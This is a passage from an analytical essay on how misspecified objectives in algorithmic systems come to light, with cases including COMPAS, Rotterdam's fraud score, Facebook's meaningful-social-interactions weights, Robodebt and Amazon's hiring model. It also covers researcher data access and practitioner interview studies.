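To see why, suppose that police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. A score flags 60% of the rearrested people in each group, which is 300 in A and 240 in B. Suppose the score also passes Northpointe's test, with 60% of the people it flags in each group being rearrested. It must then flag 500 people in A and 400 in B, including 200 in A and 160 in B who are not rearrested. These false alarms make up 40% of the 500 people in A who are not rearrested and 27% of the 600 in B.

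In general,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the group's rearrest rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. FPR is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores of any kind. Their versions of the two sides' conditions can all hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

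Part of the dispute was therefore about what the score should achieve. Someone who wants judges to be able to interpret a score consistently will side with Northpointe, while ProPublica's view will appeal to those who want people who won't reoffend to have the same chance of a high score, whatever their race. An audit can measure how far a score falls short of each goal, but people still have to decide which goal matters more.

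Neither Northpointe nor ProPublica tested whether rearrest was a good proxy for crime. Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that the score predicted "a new misdemeanor or felony offense", but both organizations checked it against arrests. Suppose that half the people in each of two neighborhoods reoffend, and that police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The rearrest rates would be 45% and 30%. A score that predicted rearrest perfectly would pass both organizations' tests and still rate one neighborhood as more dangerous than the other. ProPublica found unequal errors in predicting rearrest, but its figures can't be used to measure how much harm came from using rearrest to stand for crime.

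ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data. The mistake inflated the rearrest rates, and therefore the figures in the third row of the table, but not the error rates that ProPublica had emphasized.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

In March 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. The city had built the model with the consultancy Accenture. From 2017 to 2021, the model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and each year officials investigated about a thousand of those with the highest scores.

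*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of records requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model and source code. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts that summarized it, but the reporters found the real data, without names, in the code behind the charts. Most municipalities are less forthcoming, as Feathers wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

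The reporters had the model, so they could run experiments on it. They made one copy of the data in which everyone spoke poor Dutch and another in which everyone spoke it well. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first copy. In the same kind of test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. The model flagged more than five times as many people when everyone was a migrant mother as when everyone was a single Dutch man. Some of these imaginary people had unlikely combinations of traits, but the method isolates the effect of each trait much better than comparing real groups.

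The documents also showed that the model had learned from past investigations, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The city had picked some of the people investigated at random, and others because of anonymous tips or because it was looking into a particular group, such as young men in one neighborhood. About half the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, although age influenced the scores more than any other variable.

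All this suggests that past investigations are a poor proxy for fraud, but Braun and colleagues couldn't prove it. They had the model, but their data did not include the result of each investigation, so they couldn't check whether the people the model flagged had cheated more often than others. If younger recipients do break the rules more often, some of the difference in scores is accurate. ProPublica had the outcomes but not the model. Neither group could compare a known label with independent evidence about the target, as the researchers in the hospital study did.

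### How companies and agencies keep outsiders out

Developers' lack of data is a poor explanation for why outsiders find harmful proxy objectives on platforms. Facebook could have repeated the ad experiment without paying for ads, and with better data on who clicked. Twitter could have surveyed far more of its users. In these cases, access matters mostly because the company controls who else can study its platform.

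Public agencies have some of the same control and may exercise it by contract. In 2020, when school exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, designed an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The Royal Statistical Society offered the help of two independent experts, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), the society's president and one of its vice-presidents, wrote that the agreement would have barred the experts for five years from revealing unpublished information about how Ofqual chose its model, such as who had set the limit on grade inflation. The society raised its concerns in May and waited 51 days for a reply, which did not address the terms.

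Ofqual (2020) maintained that the agreement covered only confidential information, and that advisers could comment freely on the model once its details were public. Both accounts can be true. Under such an agreement, the experts could have criticized the finished method but not disclosed how Ofqual had arrived at it, and the main problem was the choice of objective. In an earlier letter, Ashby and Witherspoon complained that the model prioritized keeping national results within a percentage point or two of previous years. It treated each school's ranking of its students as free of error, and used students' own past results only to judge the school's record. Stable national results are a reasonable goal, but students also want the grades they would have earned.

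Ofqual's grading algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, and Ofqual dropped it after widespread criticism. The Royal Statistical Society had been asking since April about unreliable rankings and about schools whose results vary from year to year. Without access to the data, it could identify likely faults but could not confirm them before students got their grades.

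Companies can also cut off research that is already under way. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to its data (Bloomberg, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project also lost their access, according to a statement in Flux (2021).

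Facebook complained that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. At first it also suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had forced it to act, but it soon dropped that justification while maintaining its general concern about privacy. Levine (2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the claim about the agreement was inaccurate, as the company had by then acknowledged. He added that the agreement "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (quoted in U.S. Senate, 2021).

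One of the researchers, Laura Edelson, pointed out that Facebook acted hours after the team told it they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad, but Facebook had already sent the team a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the 2020 election, so the new study may not have been the reason.

In August 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements. It describes the new tool as more comprehensive, but according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024), researchers have to apply to use it, and most commercial newsrooms did not qualify.

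CrowdTangle was more useful for noticing that something was wrong than for explaining it, because it did not show what the ranking algorithm was optimizing or what any one user saw. A reporter could browse it and see that a certain kind of post was doing strangely well, whereas an application process suits people who already have a research question. Some methods have also become harder to repeat. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter (now X) withdrew free data access for academics in 2023. Milli and colleagues had used its data service that same year to build their chronological feeds.

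### The Meta election studies

Researchers who get a company's help can run experiments that no outsider could run alone, but they depend on the company. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a series of studies. In one, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. They found no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months.

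This result is compatible with the one from Twitter, because a post can make someone angrier at the other side for a few minutes without changing that person's views. As Milli and colleagues point out, the Meta experiment also couldn't measure how ranking affects what people write. Participants with a chronological feed were still reading posts by people who had learned what the ranked feed rewards.

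The same experiment found that Facebook users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the ranking algorithm look protective. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues showed that the comparison was misleading. After the election, Meta had temporarily changed the ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, which used that feed. The paper reporting the experiment did not account for these emergency changes.

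Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the company can still change what the control group receives. Researchers therefore need both the data and a dated record of changes to the algorithm, and only the company can supply a complete record.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right to some of this data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Under Article 40, researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children, can ask these companies for public data like posts and view counts. Since October 2025, they can also request data that is not public, but a national regulator must first vet them and approve the request.

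About 25 platforms now fall under the rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The conference talk it reports on called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, and classed ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission has also begun to enforce the right of access. Its first non-compliance decision under the Act, in December 2025, included a finding that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

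The meaning of "data" is still in dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define the word, and that platforms interpret it as aggregated, anonymous data sets they design themselves. Such a data set might record how many people saw a post. It would be less likely to include the weight a ranking algorithm gives each kind of engagement, or the company's own surveys of user satisfaction, which would be more useful for finding a misspecified objective. Article 40 lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but researchers have no such power.

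### Inferring objectives and intentions from effects

Outside tests can establish effects on users fairly well, but different objectives can produce the same effects. Facebook's ad results might have looked much the same if its software had been predicting clicks, predicting how long people would look at an ad, or imitating the choices of past advertisers. Ali and colleagues could point to predicted engagement largely because Facebook's help pages described the auction. Most of what is known about the signals in Twitter's ranking also comes from the company, which published much of its code in 2023.

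A model's effects show even less about what staff knew. Rotterdam's source code contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, so someone who worked on the model had evidently thought about the risk. But the city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

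By either the city's account or WIRED's, Rotterdam knew of the risk of bias well before the reporters published their findings. The city told Braun and colleagues that similar internal checks had found bias, that it had changed the model's variables four times, and that it had suspended the model in 2021 because it couldn't remove the bias. WIRED's account puts more weight on government-backed auditors, whose criticism preceded the suspension.

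The city's claim that it already knew about the bias gives some support to the selective publicity explanation, since most people heard of the bias from journalists and not from the city. But the city made this claim after the reporters had shown it their results, when it had an obvious reason to say so. Documents its staff wrote before 2021 would be better evidence.

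## What leaked documents and official inquiries show insiders knew

For a few harmful systems, documents that staff wrote at the time have become public through leaks, official inquiries and lawsuits. In three well-known cases, they show that someone inside noticed the fault early, and in two of those cases before the system launched. People tend to say that developers "missed" a fault once an outsider has exposed it, but the word is inaccurate in these cases because it implies that no one inside noticed.

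| Step | Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Australia's Robodebt | Amazon's hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Late 2017: an employee, before launch | November 2014: government lawyers, before launch | 2015: the team building it |
| Confirm | 2018–2020: staff researchers | 2017: a tribunal | 2015: the same team |
| Act | 2020, in part | November 2019 | Edits first, abandoned by early 2017 |
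| Publish | September 2021: press, from a former employee's documents | Late 2016: recipients and press | October 2018: Reuters, from inside sources |

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and the company feared they might eventually leave. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor posts that got friends and family interacting, because research suggested this was better for people than passive viewing. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found both motives in internal memos and training videos.

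If well-being was the target, the proxy was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) gives the weights from an internal note. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare with no added text, and a comment of at least about five different words earned 30. Facebook could multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.3 for total strangers. Such a comment from a total stranger was therefore worth nine points, whether kind or abusive. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who released the documents, said in evidence for UK Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) that hate speech and bullying could count as meaningful until November 2020.

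Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments and predicted how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which was good for Facebook but isn't the same as well-being. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch.

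Before any of this reached the public, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversy, according to a news report reposted by Canal Meio. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while one about a fight between political figures would get angry faces and so be shown to more people. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company knew about the risk and was working against "engagement bait".

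In the summer of 2018, after the launch, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. That fall, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking was rewarding divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. Peretti had access to BuzzFeed's own traffic figures, and he also had a grievance, because that traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. Facebook's researchers took up the question and reported in a November 2018 memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the problem extended to 13 other popular publishers and sites.

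In April 2019, two researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led the party to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics, so these complaints are weak evidence on their own. By November, another study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political and health misinformation than on other political and health posts.

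The best confirmation came from tests of "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that cutting it back for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. She wrote afterward that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

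Facebook reduced the weight of the angry face in stages and finally set it to zero in September 2020. A planning document from that July records that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". Outsiders could not see the weight until a year later.

The company could move faster when the proxy hurt its business. In April 2018, according to a later internal note that Metz quotes, it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video instead. That response took about five months, while the response to the angry face took almost three years from the first warning, partly because a company counts its daily users automatically, whereas linking a reaction to misinformation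 takes research. This is a weaker excuse for the delay after November 2019.

Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers gave the documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors. The Wall Street Journal published its articles that September, and a group of 17 news organizations obtained redacted copies of the documents soon after. By then, outsiders could add little to what staff had found about the formula, though outside researchers later measured a similar effect on Twitter.

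Facebook's executives disputed how the press and Haugen interpreted the documents. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had a team to deal with it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another executive, quoted by Michigan Public (2021), said he "would categorically deny" that the company profits from promoting inflammatory content. These replies concern whether Facebook caused or wanted polarization, and they don't contradict the record of staff warnings about the formula.

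Some of the coverage overreached. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post had focused on anger even though the extra weight applied equally to all five emojis, including "love". Haugen herself told the UK Parliament that Facebook never set out to favor divisive content, and that doing so was a side effect of its choices. The documents fit an account in which the company chose a proxy for defensible reasons and was then slow to correct it.

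### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It applied a proxy automatically and on a large scale, though it involved no machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

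Averaging annual income works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and correctly receives the full $600 for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight, and someone earning that much should receive only $150. The system calculates that she was overpaid by $450 thirteen times and owes $5,850. The error affects people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits.

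Officials at the Department of Human Services set out the idea in June 2014, in a document that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice, and in November 2014 its lawyers answered that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account in an Australian law journal, the official inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Human Services therefore appears to have been building the system without a clear warning that Social Services already had. The scheme went ahead as a budget measure in 2015.

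Later legal advice inside the government was worse. According to extracts from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia, the lawyers seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. In effect, they treated the proxy's result as evidence that the proxy was right. The report calls this "an extraordinary assumption" and says that nobody seems to have considered the need for real evidence of a breach. This is a clear example of an organizational blind spot, although others in the government had already received a correct warning.

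Recipients could see the fault because their payslips showed what they had earned and when. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, many shared their stories online, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Some took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not file an appeal, which would have led to a public ruling. Carney later criticized the scheme in a law journal.

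Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies. In November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. That month it conceded a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a recipient, Deanna Amato. The public pressure and the legal challenge had both come from outsiders.

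A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, according to the summary in Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became policy. She wrote in the preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), that she also found little interest in whether the scheme was legal, officials who went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis.

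Lack of access can't explain much here, because anyone who knew how the calculation worked could see, without any data, that it would fail for people with irregular earnings. The findings support both incentives and blind spots as explanations, and suggest that they affected different people.

### Amazon's hiring model

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's abandoned hiring model comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs used resemblance to patterns in ten years of résumés, most of them from men, as a proxy for talent, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

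By 2015, Amazon's team had realized that its hiring model was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. However, the model also favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed", according to an extract on the blog Super Punch (2018). Editing a list of words does not change the proxy, and a model can still find other traces of gender. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out the model learning new ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

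The case is a good example of selective publicity. Insiders did everything except publish, and the public probably heard about it only because five people talked to a reporter.

Amazon also had less to lose than Facebook. Its tool was experimental and returned results "almost at random", according to Arab News' version of the Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). A company can easily give up a model that doesn't work, so Amazon's decision to scrap this one is weak evidence of what it would have done with a biased model that recruiters loved. The account also comes from unnamed sources rather than documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about bias.

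### Lawsuits over young users

Since 2025, lawsuits in the United States over social media and young people have made more internal material public. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes messages in which a Meta researcher allegedly compared Instagram to a drug and wrote that orders from the top were about "making sure people keep coming back for more". If genuine, the messages show that the researcher thought the company was pursuing frequent use at users' expense. But this is one person's opinion in a chat with a colleague, and opposing lawyers selected the messages.

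Other documents in these cases are less directly about what the systems optimize. In a 2016 email about live video, Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about their teenagers' videos would probably ruin the product. According to a slide about YouTube, accounts belonging to children under the permitted age had operated for an average of 938 days before detection. YouTube called the slide "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework".

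The plaintiffs' allegations go further than the public documents. In a brief of more than 200 pages that cites sealed material, they claim that Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%, and that the company then published only the 3.1%, as an upper bound. If that is right, staff had confirmed a widespread problem and the company had published the less alarming part of the result. Readers can't judge this without the underlying study, because much depends on what the researchers counted as mild.

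In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, with a penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and plans to appeal the New Mexico one, and maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

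The Los Angeles verdict is only indirect evidence about proxy objectives. US law shields platforms from most liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The jury did not have to decide what the ranking algorithms were optimizing, or when particular employees knew about the harm.

A larger federal case might have answered more of these questions, but Meta settled before Zuckerberg could testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle the claims of 47 states. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this harmed them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend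 its record. The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true.

### Why a finding against the metric is costly

Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to judge its own work. When Zuckerberg announced the change, he gave product managers a new goal of helping people interact. A team that found a fault in the formula was therefore questioning the figure colleagues used to show they had succeeded.

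Suppose a feed averages 100 points per user each day, 10 of them from angry arguments. A fix removes the arguments, and the posts that replace them earn 4 points. Users may be better off, but the score falls by 6%. Once engineers have tuned a system to maximize a score, they have already made most of the changes that raise it, so nearly any further change will lower it, including one that corrects flaws in the score. The rule in Stepanov's memo, against launching anything that materially lowered MSI, would therefore tend to block the fixes that mattered most.

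The alternative is to correct the metric itself, but then the company has to reconsider every target that uses it. When the company announced the new emoji weights internally in September 2020, it told staff that "we don't expect that we need to restate our goals", but that they could discuss it if the numbers jumped a lot. This small detail from a routine notice is better evidence than most of the testimony, because its writer had no reason to persuade anyone outside the company.

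Haugen and Meta gave different accounts of whether the metric also determined people's pay. Haugen told the Senate that Facebook tied bonuses to MSI, and that if staff hurt it, "a bunch of people aren't going to get their bonuses" (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*). A senator had earlier asked the company to list the metrics it used for performance and pay. Meta (2023) did not list them, answering instead that its process "does not turn on any single goal or metric", and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Both accounts could be true if MSI was one of several goals that affected a bonus.

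Career incentives can have a similar effect even when no formula sets pay. Haugen told the UK Parliament that Facebook promoted people who could focus on the goals they were given, and not necessarily those who asked about public safety. She also said that staff saw safety as a cost. In Robodebt, the money the government expected to recover played much the same role as MSI. An official who showed that averaging could not prove a debt would have taken expected savings away from a minister.

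Despite these incentives, Facebook employed researchers to find problems of this kind, and they found them. Those incentives mattered most when managers had to decide whether to act. Some reasons for delay were not financial. When one researcher asked in January 2020 why all the emojis still had equal weight, a colleague answered that "the voice of caution won out", because giving them different weights meant passing judgment on people's emotions. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire.

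### Leaks favor ignored warnings

Leaked documents can prove that insiders knew about a particular fault, but they can't show how often insiders know and are ignored. People seldom leak a memo about a fault that the company fixed the same week, and plaintiffs' lawyers have no use for one. Suppose a company's staff raise 100 sound warnings and managers heed 80 of them. If half of the ignored warnings become public but only one in twenty of the heeded ones do, readers will see 10 ignored warnings and 4 heeded ones. They will conclude that the company ignores about 70% of warnings, when it ignores 20%.

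Even a large leak is incomplete. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published a set of the documents and described them as an "unfiltered, if fragmented" record. They withheld two parts of a series of internal notes about MSI because they contained sensitive information. A Royal Commission can demand even embarrassing documents, so its account of a single case is less selective. But governments order such inquiries after disasters, so there has been none into a welfare system whose officials caught the error in time.

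Hindsight also distorts the record. The employee who asked about emojis in 2017 turned out to be right, but in a company of that size, other people were probably worrying about other parts of the same launch, and nobody leaks the worries that came to nothing. It would be unfair to say that Facebook knew in 2017 that the angry face would spread misinformation, because it had only one good question and no data. By the end of 2019 it had surveys, complaints from publishers and political parties, and its own research, so the charge that it knew is much harder to rebut.

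## What developers and auditors say in interviews and surveys

Leaks and official inquiries mostly concern disasters, so researchers have studied how ordinary projects choose and check their objectives by interviewing and surveying staff and, in a few cases, working alongside them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns.) Studies from before 2023 often describe fairness testing as improvised, with developers starting it after a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. Many later studies describe specialist staff and established in-house procedures.

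This progress may not extend to the choice of objective. Deng and colleagues found that companies' tools mostly evaluate a model's outputs and give little support at earlier stages. Recent studies do describe teams that think about bias while still defining the problem, for instance by checking the training data for it. But a team could do that and still train its model to predict the wrong variable.

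One weakness of the review is its reliance on interviews, which 106 of its 161 studies used. Only three studies questioned people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. Another weakness is that all nine authors had published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

### How a business aim became a credit score

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the most detailed account of how a company chooses a target variable. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, where he could observe projects. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

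| What the team tried to predict | Why it moved on |
|---|---|
| Whether a lead was "good" | Colleagues disagreed about what this meant |
| Which dealer would finance a given person | Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp |
| The range a person's credit score fell in | Suppliers used different, overlapping ranges |
| Whether the score was above 500 | The models did little better than a coin flip near the cutoff |

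Each change was a sensible response to missing data. The cutoff of 500 came from market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth, and it spared a data scientist much of the work of reconciling the suppliers' ranges. The team also considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because they couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying it first. CarCorp halted the project two months later.

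A chain of reasonable proxies can end in a poor measure of the original goal. Suppose credit scores have a correlation of 0.8 with dealers' decisions, which have a correlation of 0.8 with being financeable, which has a correlation of 0.8 with being a good lead. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between credit scores and good leads is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A team that considers one step at a time may never notice the overall decline.

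The change of proxy also affected who could benefit. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have had some chance of an offer, but with the credit-score version it might never have referred anyone scoring below 500. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it could have repeated the dealers' existing biases. The staff did not explicitly debate either point. The project never produced a working system, so it harmed nobody. The researchers chose to report it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible.

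When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to separate people with slightly different low credit scores, not how hard it was to define a good lead. A researcher who had only interviewed him then, without watching the work as it happened, might not have learned that the team had started with another target.

### Choosing a target because it is easy to predict

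The fifteen data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had to make do with existing data. They weighed a target's validity (whether it measured the right thing) against how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it required and whether it would work elsewhere. They were flexible about validity, especially when the stakes seemed low, but several had fixed cutoffs for predictive performance. One would continue with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7.

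This difference probably arises because an AUC is a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. Choosing a target by its AUC favors whatever variable the available data can predict. A university researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease. Kidney disease was closely related to measurements the model already used as inputs, so it was unclear whether the model was predicting anything new. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and said the problem would matter more in a clinic.

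Colleagues can also push a team toward a worse target. One participant built a measure of students' engagement that combined several outcomes. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The participant therefore used a single outcome that those colleagues regarded as "hard data", while acknowledging that the combined measure was more valid in some ways.

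Six of the fifteen interviewees worked only in universities, and the researchers recruited everyone through their own professional networks. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these compromises happen, but not good evidence of how often companies make them.

### Learning about faults from customers and the press

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at ten major companies, then surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. Interviewees often said their teams did not discover serious fairness problems until customers complained or the press reported them. One software engineer said you have to release the model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate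 that their teams often found serious issues only after deployment, despite having run user studies.

The researchers found some of their interviewees by searching for news articles about biased products and contacting the teams behind them, which helps explain why the press comes up so often in the interviews. The survey spread through contacts and online groups instead, but people who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to answer it.

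The survey also asked some respondents whether their team had ever found a potential fairness issue, and 49% said yes. Among the rest, 80% suspected there were undetected issues, so only about one in ten had neither found nor suspected a problem. These answers don't fit the idea that developers never imagine anything is wrong. They also give some support to the selective publicity explanation, since journalists are unlikely to have heard about most of the issues these teams found. However, the questions covered all kinds of unfairness, and many of the problems may have come from something other than a misspecified objective, such as too few training images of some group.

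Some developers who suspected problems had not found them because they did not know which groups to check. For a tool that grades writing, the important division might be between native speakers and everyone else, which a team that thinks only of race and gender would miss. User studies were often too small to help, and one researcher who worked on chatbots could get only eight or ten participants at a time. Other teams had no data on individuals' race or gender, which school policies and privacy law often prevent education companies from collecting. A team that worked on automated hiring tried to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided the guesses were too unreliable to use. In these cases developers lacked data they needed, although outsiders would often have lacked it too.

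Incentives also mattered. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Interviewees said their teams searched systematically for security flaws but took a reactive approach to fairness.

Some teams found faults through their own tests. One developer said a carefully designed test set revealed that an image-captioning system often labeled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional".

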